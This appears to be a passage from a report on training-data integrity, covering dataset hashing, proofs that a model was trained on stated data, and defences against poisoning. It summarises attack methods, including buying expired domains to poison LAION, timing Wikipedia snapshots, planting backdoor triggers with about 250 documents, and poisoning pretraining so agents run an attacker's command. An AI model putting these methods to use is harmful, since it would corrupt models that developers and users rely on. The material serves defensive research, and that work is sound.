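A developer who checks data only on arrival will miss later tampering. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue for checking datasets and models every time a program loads them, ideally on the graphics processor (GPU) that does the training. They cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

Standard signing tools hash a file from beginning to end on an ordinary processor. GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the function, or roughly 330 megabytes a second at the slowest. Sentry cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU and combines the results in a hash tree. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as a 64-core AMD processor. The gain was much smaller for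 SHA-256 than for the newer SHA-3, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

Gan and Ghodsi also measured the cost of checking training data in batches of 32 items.

| | 50,000 small images | 40,000 text items |
|---|---|---|
| Checks as a share of data-loading and preparation time, ordinary processor | 41% | 76% |
| The same, GPU | 13% | 5% |
| Extra storage for hashes and source labels | 6.5% | 5% |

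These datasets are tiny, with the images totaling only about 150 megabytes, but hashing time grows in proportion to the data, so we can roughly estimate it for larger sets. At 330 megabytes a second, one machine would need about 12 seconds to hash the retailer's million records of 4 kilobytes each. It would need a little over two days for the roughly 60 terabytes of text in K2-Horizon's first pretraining stage, and 50 machines could finish in about an hour. Reading the data from storage may well take longer than hashing it. The computing required is therefore not a good reason to leave training text unhashed.

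Shuffling is a more awkward problem. Training programs usually read data in random order and mix items from several suppliers, whereas a hash tree needs a fixed order. Sentry uses lattice hashing for datasets, which adds the items' hashes together:

total = h(item 1) + h(item 2) + … + h(item k), modulo a fixed number

The hashes add up to the same total in any order, and a developer can remove an item by subtracting its hash. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the total that the supplier signed. Going from one supplier to 128 made the checks only 15% slower.

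But a total that ignores order can't reveal a reordering attack, so the developer has to protect the random seed separately. Sentry also can't compare the totals until it has read the whole dataset. By then the model may have trained on altered items, in which case the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Dahme's program avoids this by checking everything before training, which means reading the data twice.

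### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the owner of a website can change what a user receives from it without any change to the list.

Domain names also expire, and then anyone can buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To test the effect safely, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified the picture they had chosen.

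People were still downloading these datasets years after publication. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer records a SHA-256 hash of each image when collecting it. The user's download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match. The timing matters because COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. If the maintainers had downloaded the images again that day to hash them, they could have certified an attacker's replacements.

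The check also rejects harmless changes. Website owners crop, resize and reformat images, and each of these edits changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions 3M images, downloaded in 2018, with those returned by the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images would no longer match after a year.

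A perceptual hash changes little when an image is resized or compressed, so it would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues reject the method as a defence. Newer work such as *Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthens perceptual hashes against evasion, where someone alters an image so that it no longer matches. A poisoner needs a bad image that does match, so resistance to evasion doesn't show that these hashes would stop poisoning.

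Developers can avoid the trade-off by keeping their own copies. The retailer stores each page as its crawler fetched it and checks that copy against its hash, so later edits to the live site don't affect the result. This works less well for a public dataset whose maintainer may not redistribute the images.

Since the attack became known, maintainers have added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they received. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a list of 12.8 billion images, with a SHA-256 hash for each as a safeguard against poisoning. DataComp's users still have to collect the images from the web themselves, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. However, three other large datasets released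 after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no such hashes.

Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if users don't check them. Two older collections of face photographs, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes before the attack became known, although PubFig's maintainers added them only in a later version. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that in each case only one could check the hashes. LAION-5B's maintainers had released hashes of the image addresses and captions, so the hashes would still match if someone replaced every picture.

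The maintainer, or an intruder in the maintainer's systems, could also give different lists to different users. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of the addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on Certificate Transparency, so users can confirm they all have the same list.

### Valid signatures on bad data

A thief with the retailer's private key can put a valid signature on an altered dataset. A log limits the damage because the retailer can watch for entries it didn't make and, once it discovers the theft, can keep trusting the roots it logged before the key was stolen. Without a log, the thief could backdate signatures, which would cast doubt on everything the retailer had signed with that key.

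Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and check data are trustworthy. Sentry would therefore stop an intern who altered a stored dataset, but not one whose job included signing it, because that intern could sign the altered version without stealing anything. The retailer could require signatures from two people in different teams, but that helps only if the second person looks at the data before signing. The retailer should also protect the checking program, since an intruder who controls it can make it report success every time.

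A log or a second signature doesn't help if the data was false before anyone hashed it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a snapshot would capture a given article. An attacker could insert false text just before then. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia took no other measures, such as blocking the attacker's accounts. An editor may remove the false text from the live article within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot, and everyone who downloads that snapshot will see a matching hash.

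## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded data

Suppose the retailer hires an outside company to run its monthly training. The retailer sends the March dataset, whose root it has signed and logged, and gets back a model. The signed root proves what the retailer sent, but not that the company trained on all of those records, or only on them. The company might have skipped half of them to save computing time, or mixed in another customer's data. A regulator who asks the retailer which data its assistant was trained on has the same problem, because the retailer could produce an intact, correctly signed dataset that it never used.

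Testing a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that it was trained on a particular record, according to research cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). The evidence has to come from the training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for the problem of convincing a verifier that certain data produced a given set of parameters. Even a perfect proof would show only that the trainer used the stated data, which may be poisoned, as *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) points out.

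### Signed statements about the run

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a dataset or model. For a training run, it can contain the run's lineage record and a hash of the finished model. The hash prevents anyone from passing the attestation off as a description of another model. Tan and colleagues propose producing attestations with two existing software-security tools, in-toto for the format and Sigstore for the signatures.

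Someone also has to check the signed statement. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every outside model, dataset and software package must pass before it enters training or goes live. The gate verifies the signature, compares the hashes, scans for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. If an engineer downloads a model that has no signed statement, the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. They have not yet measured how much the gate would catch or how much it would slow people down.

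With a signed attestation, the trainer commits to nothing in advance, and the verifier has to trust whoever signed it. If the training company lies about the data, its signature might help the retailer in court, but it won't reveal the lie. Attestations work best against outsiders, such as someone who swaps the model on its way to the retailer.

### Letting the chip sign

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes every record it reads and the model it writes, the signed statement links the two, and the training company can't edit that statement. The verifier needs the manufacturer's public key and the hash of a training program that somebody has inspected. Akgül and colleagues doubt that hardware alone can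 settle disputes about which data a run used, and it can't do so if the program doesn't hash its input.

The verifier now has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, these chips typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so they also need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Current versions are also unsuitable for training the largest models, whose parameters fill several terabytes of memory, but the retailer's assistant is presumably much smaller.

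Governments that want to check on one another face a further difficulty. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that a handful of companies own the chip designs, and estimate that chips made specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### Re-running part of the training

A verifier who trusts neither the trainer nor the chip maker can repeat the training and compare the results. Since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, Choi and colleagues have the verifier repeat only parts. The trainer hands over the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the checkpoint the trainer saved there.

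Re-running a few segments is likely to detect widespread cheating. If a run has 18 segments and the trainer used undeclared data in nine of them, re-running two at random has a 76% chance of including at least one of those nine. If the trainer cheated in only one segment, the chance falls to 11%.

A dishonest trainer could also invent a history for a model it already has. It might choose starting parameters close to the finished ones, or arrange the data so that apparently honest training ends in the right place. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the dataset:

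s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, ‖ joins values end to end, and r is a number the trainer picks. The seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one record produces a completely different order, so the trainer can't adjust the data until it fits.

The method also includes a cheap test that covers every segment. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this as

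M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

where W is a checkpoint and loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the trainer reported the order truthfully, M should jump for each record in the segment that contained it. Testing 1% of the records this way costs the verifier about 1.3% of the computation that the original training took.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Their tests exposed invented checkpoints, skipped data and training histories spliced together from two runs. Memorisation tests can't reveal added data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. But when the researchers secretly added 5% of program code to one segment, the parameters changed by a suspiciously large amount, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.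 Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

The method also requires the verifier to see all the data and parameters and to have hardware that can reproduce the run. The dataset must exist before training starts, which excludes reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own practice answers during training. Monthly retraining on fixed batches still works, because the retailer can derive a new seed from each month's dataset.

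### Why two honest runs disagree

Re-running is complicated because the same data and code usually don't give the same parameters on GPUs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how it schedules the work. Two runs therefore differ in their last digits, and later steps can magnify the difference. Another type of GPU may use a different order.

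Choi and colleagues accept a re-run of the training if it ends close enough to the reported checkpoint. Trainers can hide small changes if the tolerance is generous, but a strict tolerance will reject honest trainers too.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to keep hardware differences from making the auditor's results differ from the trainer's. The trainer calculates with more precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and shares its rounding decisions for borderline values so that the auditor rounds the same way. This produced identical parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

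If both sides have the same hardware, the trainer can force a fixed order of operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown is greater when several GPUs share the work within each layer, because the settings that guarantee a fixed order can reduce communication speed between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

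### Why absence is harder to prove

Proving that a model trained on a record requires a path through the hash tree and evidence that one training step used that record. To prove that the model never trained on it, the trainer must account for every step that changed the parameters.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an easy way to get past a careless check. The developer first trains on private data, then presents the resulting model as its starting point and trains honestly on the declared data, so every step the verifier examines is genuine. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this for models trained from scratch, because the verifier can recompute the starting parameters. But the retailer starts from somebody else's model, and its April version starts from March's. To show that the April assistant never learned from a certain customer's chat, the retailer would need complete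 evidence for every earlier month and for the original model.

Even with a complete list of the training data, it can be unclear what counts as the record. A developer could train on a paraphrase or translation of the record, or on text generated by another model that was trained on it, and a search for the record's hash would find none of these.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) claims to prove both that a training run used certain data and that it didn't use other data. Liu and Sharma developed the method for research papers, where readers want to know that a model didn't train on the test questions. The trainer runs a program that checks the training as it happens and writes a certificate, instead of handing over checkpoints for later examination.

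The first entry in the certificate fixes the starting parameters, the code for one update, and a one-time number that identifies the attempt. It also fixes the starting state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages between updates. The program then does the following for each update:

1. It records a hash of the data, along with short fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser's state.
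2. The GPU carries out the update, and the program records new fingerprints.
3. A hash of the record so far decides whether to check this update. In the tests, this happened 1% of the time.
4. If so, the program repeats the update from its inputs and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one and discards the signing key.

The trainer must commit to each result before learning whether it will be checked, so it can't train honestly only when a check is coming. Each update's starting fingerprints must also match the previous update's final ones, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded update between two recorded ones.

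Hashing billions of parameters at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each parameter matrix θ by a fixed, narrow random matrix Q and hashes the product θQ. If Q has l columns, a cheat would have to alter at least l + 1 numbers in a row of θ to change that row without changing the product.

To check whether a passage was in the training data, the verifier hashes it and searches for the hash in the certificate, which contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in that data. A match shows that the trainer used the passage. If there is no match and the rest of the certificate is valid, the trainer probably didn't use the passage, at least not word for word.

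Liu and Sharma say the method covers both undeclared additions and false claims to have left something out when the model and its training data are public. When only the model is public, they claim only that it covers undeclared additions. The two categories overlap, because a trainer who secretly uses text that it promised to leave out does both.

An honest run always passes, and a dishonest run is less likely to pass the more often the trainer cheated. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser's state, which the program compares in full whenever it checks an update. If the program checks 1% of updates, the probability that k updates trained on undeclared data all go unnoticed is at most about 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and about 1% for 460.

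In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method detected undeclared text almost every time in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread that text evenly through the training run. If a trainer put it all into one update, that update would have only a 1% chance of being checked. Checking more often would raise that chance but require more work.

The formal guarantee is much weaker if the trainer alters the parameters directly and leaves the optimiser's state alone. In the worst case, the chance of catching one such update is only guaranteed to be

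p(l + 1) / N

where p is the share of updates checked and N is the number of parameters. With 1% checks, 20 columns and 2.02 billion parameters, that is about one in ten billion. The experiments are more reassuring. Liu and Sharma tried to make a 100-million-parameter model respond differently to chosen texts without disturbing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed all the attempts they show.

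With this method, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The verifier can read the certificate from start to finish on one processor core without holding all of it in memory. The program largely avoids the rounding problem because it repeats updates on the trainer's own GPUs.

However, that means the checks run on a machine that the suspect controls. The program that signs the certificate is obfuscated, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it. They describe a stronger version that replaces the obfuscation with cryptographic proofs, but they use obfuscation because it is faster. They did not conduct a full professional security audit, but they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence,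 since people regularly break obfuscated software when they have enough time and a good reason.

Liu and Sharma also assume that nothing is hidden in the starting parameters. The retailer could use the method to show which records went into April's retraining, but it would still have to trust the base model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The training company publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the data and the starting parameters without disclosing them. It later supplies a proof that it produced the model by training on that data from those parameters. The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, not the company, its computers or a chip maker.

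To produce the proof, the company writes each training step as equations on whole numbers, commits to the intermediate results and answers random challenges about them. Most of the computation in a model is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false total will almost certainly fail at least one of them. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep neural networks. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes just under a second per update for 10 million parameters, which they consider too slow to be practical.

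Akgül and colleagues apply the idea to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small added set of parameters. The trainer commits to a hash tree of the records, each with its source and licence, and to a description of the training procedure. The proof for each step shows that the batch came from that tree and that the update followed the procedure. The trainer can keep secret which records were in the batch and can prove that it respected quotas, such as a limit on each language. The trainer then combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

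Producing the proof takes the most time. Proving each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with an input of 2,048 tokens, or roughly two of the retailer's 4-kilobyte records. If one step covers two records, proving a single pass over the retailer's 10,000 staff corrections would take between 23 and 43 hours. All 1,000,000 records would take three to six months, unless the company bought more machines. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) indicates that Akgül and colleagues did not report the size of their model.

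*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves training steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues, who call the system VeriLoRA, report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model also uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

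Rounding is also a problem here because the equations require exact whole numbers, so these systems replace ordinary GPU arithmetic with an approximation. Akgül and colleagues found that the approximation made their model 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. If a company trained in the ordinary way and proved the approximate version afterward, the proof would cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

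Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of the computation by not proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset that includes the root of a hash tree. The model's provider commits to the change in the parameters from fine-tuning and combines it with random-looking numbers that depend on the signed description. The provider can then prove in under a second that the signature is valid and that it did the arithmetic correctly.

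Namazi and colleagues say this gives a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the dataset. This doesn't seem to follow, because none of the calculations they describe uses the training examples. A provider could fine-tune on other data, take the difference and combine it with the same numbers. The proof shows that the provider holds a signed description of the dataset, but the verifier still has to trust the provider's claim that it trained on the data.

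The measured costs of all these methods are hard to compare directly, because the researchers used different models and hardware and proved different things.

| Method | Models tested | Measured cost | What the verifier must still accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: memorisation tests and partial re-runs | 124 million parameters in the main tests | 1.3% of training computation, plus re-runs | Small additions may escape |
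| Srivastava and colleagues: exact re-runs | 23 and 117 million | An auditor repeats the training | The auditor sees the data |
| Liu and Sharma: checks during training | 100 million to 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The obfuscated program and the starting parameters |
| Akgül and colleagues: zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | The base model |
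| Liao and colleagues: zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step | The base model |
| Namazi and colleagues: proof about a signed dataset | Fine-tuned language models | Under a second per proof | The provider's word that it trained on the dataset |

None of these tests used a model close in size to the largest commercial ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system for a model with 405 billion parameters, and estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The trainer would commit to the data and procedure beforehand and publish hashes of intermediate results during the run. Independent devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the trainer couldn't fabricate a run. An auditor would then demand zero-knowledge proofs, based on the GPU's actual arithmetic, for randomly chosen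 parts of the calculation.

Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a working version would take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only pretraining, and one of the unsolved problems is extending it to reinforcement learning, the stage where user ratings and preference data are often used.

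## Checking for data that was bad when it arrived

Hashes, logs and training proofs can't reveal that a record was already bad when it arrived. The fewer bad records it takes to change a model, the better the content check has to be.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

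The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase but write normally otherwise.

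The researchers counted a backdoor as working if adding the phrase raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

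Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. The study's largest training set had only 260 billion tokens, while K2-Horizon's first stage used about 58 times as many. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not show that an attacker could get the documents past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

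*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested data filters by replacing real comments with biased ones in stored copies of web pages and running the pages through an openly published data pipeline. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. About 0.13% of all pages therefore kept a planted comment through the whole pipeline, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. The filters also passed only 7.2% of pages with genuine comments, so they weren't recognising poison.

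In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied post-training of models whose pretraining data had been poisoned. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the figure for the rare string was 1.4% in a single run.

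So ten times the well-known 250 documents had only a faint effect on a more dangerous behaviour after clean post-training. The two follow-ups also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger in larger models, but the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models during fine-tuning. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the effect fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Treating 250 as a universal threshold would be a mistake, but the study behind that number does show that a standard can't define some small percentage of bad data as safe, because the same percentage means very different numbers of documents in different datasets.

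### What random inspection can find

Suppose a dataset has N records, k of them bad, and an inspector reads n records at random. Each draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The formula assumes independent draws, which is approximately true when the sample is a small part of the dataset. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad record they read. If they recognise each one with probability d, then k/N becomes dk/N. The table uses 250 bad records.

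| Records in the dataset | Chance of drawing a bad one in 4,000 | Chance of spotting one, if the inspector recognises half | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% | 12,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.2 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 12 million |

The retailer could just manage to read 12,000 of its million records. Reading 12 million records at one minute each would take a hundred people about a year. An inspector who recognised only one in 20 bad records would have about a 5% chance of finding any in 4,000 of the retailer's records.

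### China's sampling rule

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires service providers to filter all training data before use, and an appendix gives reference methods an assessor can use to check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

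A dataset therefore passes the manual check with up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. The check is good at finding widespread problems. If 5% of a dataset is bad, its chance of passing is only about 0.2%. At 4% the chance is roughly even, and at 3% the dataset almost always passes.

If 250 of a million records were bad, an inspector would draw one on average, and the dataset would easily pass even if the inspector recognised that record as bad. An attacker would have to plant about 40,000 bad records before the dataset had an even chance of failing this check. The software check would include about 25 of the 250, but it allows 2,000 failures in a sample of 100,000.

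The standard counts an item as bad if it contains any of 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content, including incitement, discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. A document that teaches a model to write gibberish whenever it sees a particular phrase probably fits none of them. The rule measures how much objectionable material remains after filtering, so a developer who passes it learns almost nothing about targeted poisoning.

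### Removing unusual data

Software can examine every record, so it avoids the sampling problem. One common approach is to remove outliers, items that differ greatly from data the developer trusts. ETSI supported this in 2021 with the strong claim that poisoned data has limited impact unless it lies outside the typical expected inputs. It also warned that an attacker could gradually change which data the filter classifies as normal.

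Later tests contradict the claim, at least if "unusual" refers to how the data looks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden preference, such as admiration for Ronald Reagan, write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the preference and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They then tested two filters on the data, one based on word frequencies and one that used a language model as judge. Both had caught every poisoned example in an older dataset whose poison contained a conspicuous word. On the new data, the filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones.

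Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, and in 64% when the fully informed judge chose what to remove. It still named him in 60% after another model paraphrased every answer.

But most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000. A few hundred poisoned examples among the retailer's million records would probably do very little. Draganov and colleagues also didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

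Filters have also missed poisoned data when it made up a smaller share of the total. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which most filter settings found none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. For models that handle both images and text, *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that clean and poisoned samples largely overlapped on a standard measure of distance, so no cut-off could separate them.

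In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned questions in three datasets had a lower median perplexity than clean ones, so they read as more ordinary. A filter that removed the questions with the highest perplexity, set to discard fewer than 5% of the clean ones, caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. A second filter looked for answers that a partly trained model predicted badly, but in two of the datasets practically every poisoned answer was easier to predict than every clean one. Removing the easiest answers to predict would have worked very well there, but a developer wouldn't know in advance whether to remove the easiest or the hardest.

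ETSI's claim may hold better for data's effects during training. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that computes how each example would change the model's parameters and looks for an unusual pattern in that change. The filter removed backdoor examples from fine-tuning data across several kinds of attack without making the model less useful. Computing each example's effect separately can take a lot of memory, and the filter's developers haven't tested it on pretraining.

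The documents in the 250-document study also stood out because they contained long stretches of gibberish. Some routine processing would probably have made them harmless. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text, as some developers do to make synthetic data, removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The evidence so far doesn't show that inconspicuous poison works reliably with only a few hundred documents in a large pretraining set. Outlier removal is therefore worthwhile, because it denies attackers the easiest methods.

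Filtering can't be the only defence, because an attacker can get past a good filter by planting more documents. If a filter catches 95% of the bad documents, someone who plants 5,000 still gets 250 through. If it also wrongly discards 5% of the good data, the retailer loses 50,000 useful records.

### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

ETSI's other example is to reject data that makes the model noticeably worse. The developer trains the model with and without a batch of data, tests both versions on questions kept out of training, and drops the batch if including it lowers accuracy. This catches corrupted files, large numbers of wrong labels and crude sabotage.

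The test cannot detect a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for their clean model. Souly and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on poisoned data left general abilities largely intact.

An average score can also hide narrow damage, as it did with Dahme's altered truck labels. Separate scores for each category would have exposed that attack. The retailer could keep a list of questions with known answers, including one about the refund period, and require every new model to answer them correctly. It has to protect that list as carefully as the training data.

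Another problem is the amount of computation. Testing the retailer's million records in batches of 1,000 would take 1,000 training runs. If 250 bad records were scattered among those batches, most batches would contain none and the rest would usually contain just one, which is too few to affect the score.

### Comparing and removing sources

A lineage record lets a developer group data by source, such as a web domain, supplier or public dataset, and compare the groups. ETSI suggests discarding all data from any source that looks anomalous. The Chinese standard similarly bars a provider from using a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy.

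Suppose all 250 of the retailer's bad records came from one website that supplied 2,000. They make up 0.025% of the dataset but 12.5% of that site's records. An inspector who reads 40 of the site's records at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one bad one, and will find five on average.

Reading 40 records from each of 500 such sites would mean reading 20,000, and a simple random sample of that size would draw a bad record almost as often. Sampling by site makes it easier to spot a problem with a particular site, because five bad records that would look like random noise among 20,000 are a reason to investigate when they all appear among the 40 from one site. The retailer can also read more records from sites that are new or that let anyone post, and fewer from its own policy documents.

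Once the retailer distrusts the site, it can remove all 2,000 of the site's records, or 0.2% of the retailer's data, without having to recognise the bad ones. A filter that caught 95% of the bad records would leave about a dozen behind. Removing data by source also works on data like Draganov and colleagues', if the record names the model that generated it. The retailer should also search for copies that deduplication credited to other sites. Undoing the effect on a model already trained on the data is a separate task.

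The comparison fails when poisoned data is spread thinly across many sources. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would sit on thousands of otherwise respectable sites, so each domain might contribute only one bad page. They propose separating comments from the main text before filtering, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. A lineage record could support both measures if it included which part of the page a passage came from and whether the site accepted anonymous posts. Discarding whole sources is also risky, because someone who can post on a valuable site could get the retailer to discard it.

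### Waiting before use

A developer can also quarantine new data, which means storing it for a while before training on it, in case other people discover a problem in the meantime. If the retailer had held the parcel carrier's page for a week and fetched it again on 10 March, it would have seen that the vandalised text from 3 March was gone. It could then have kept only the passages that appeared in both copies.

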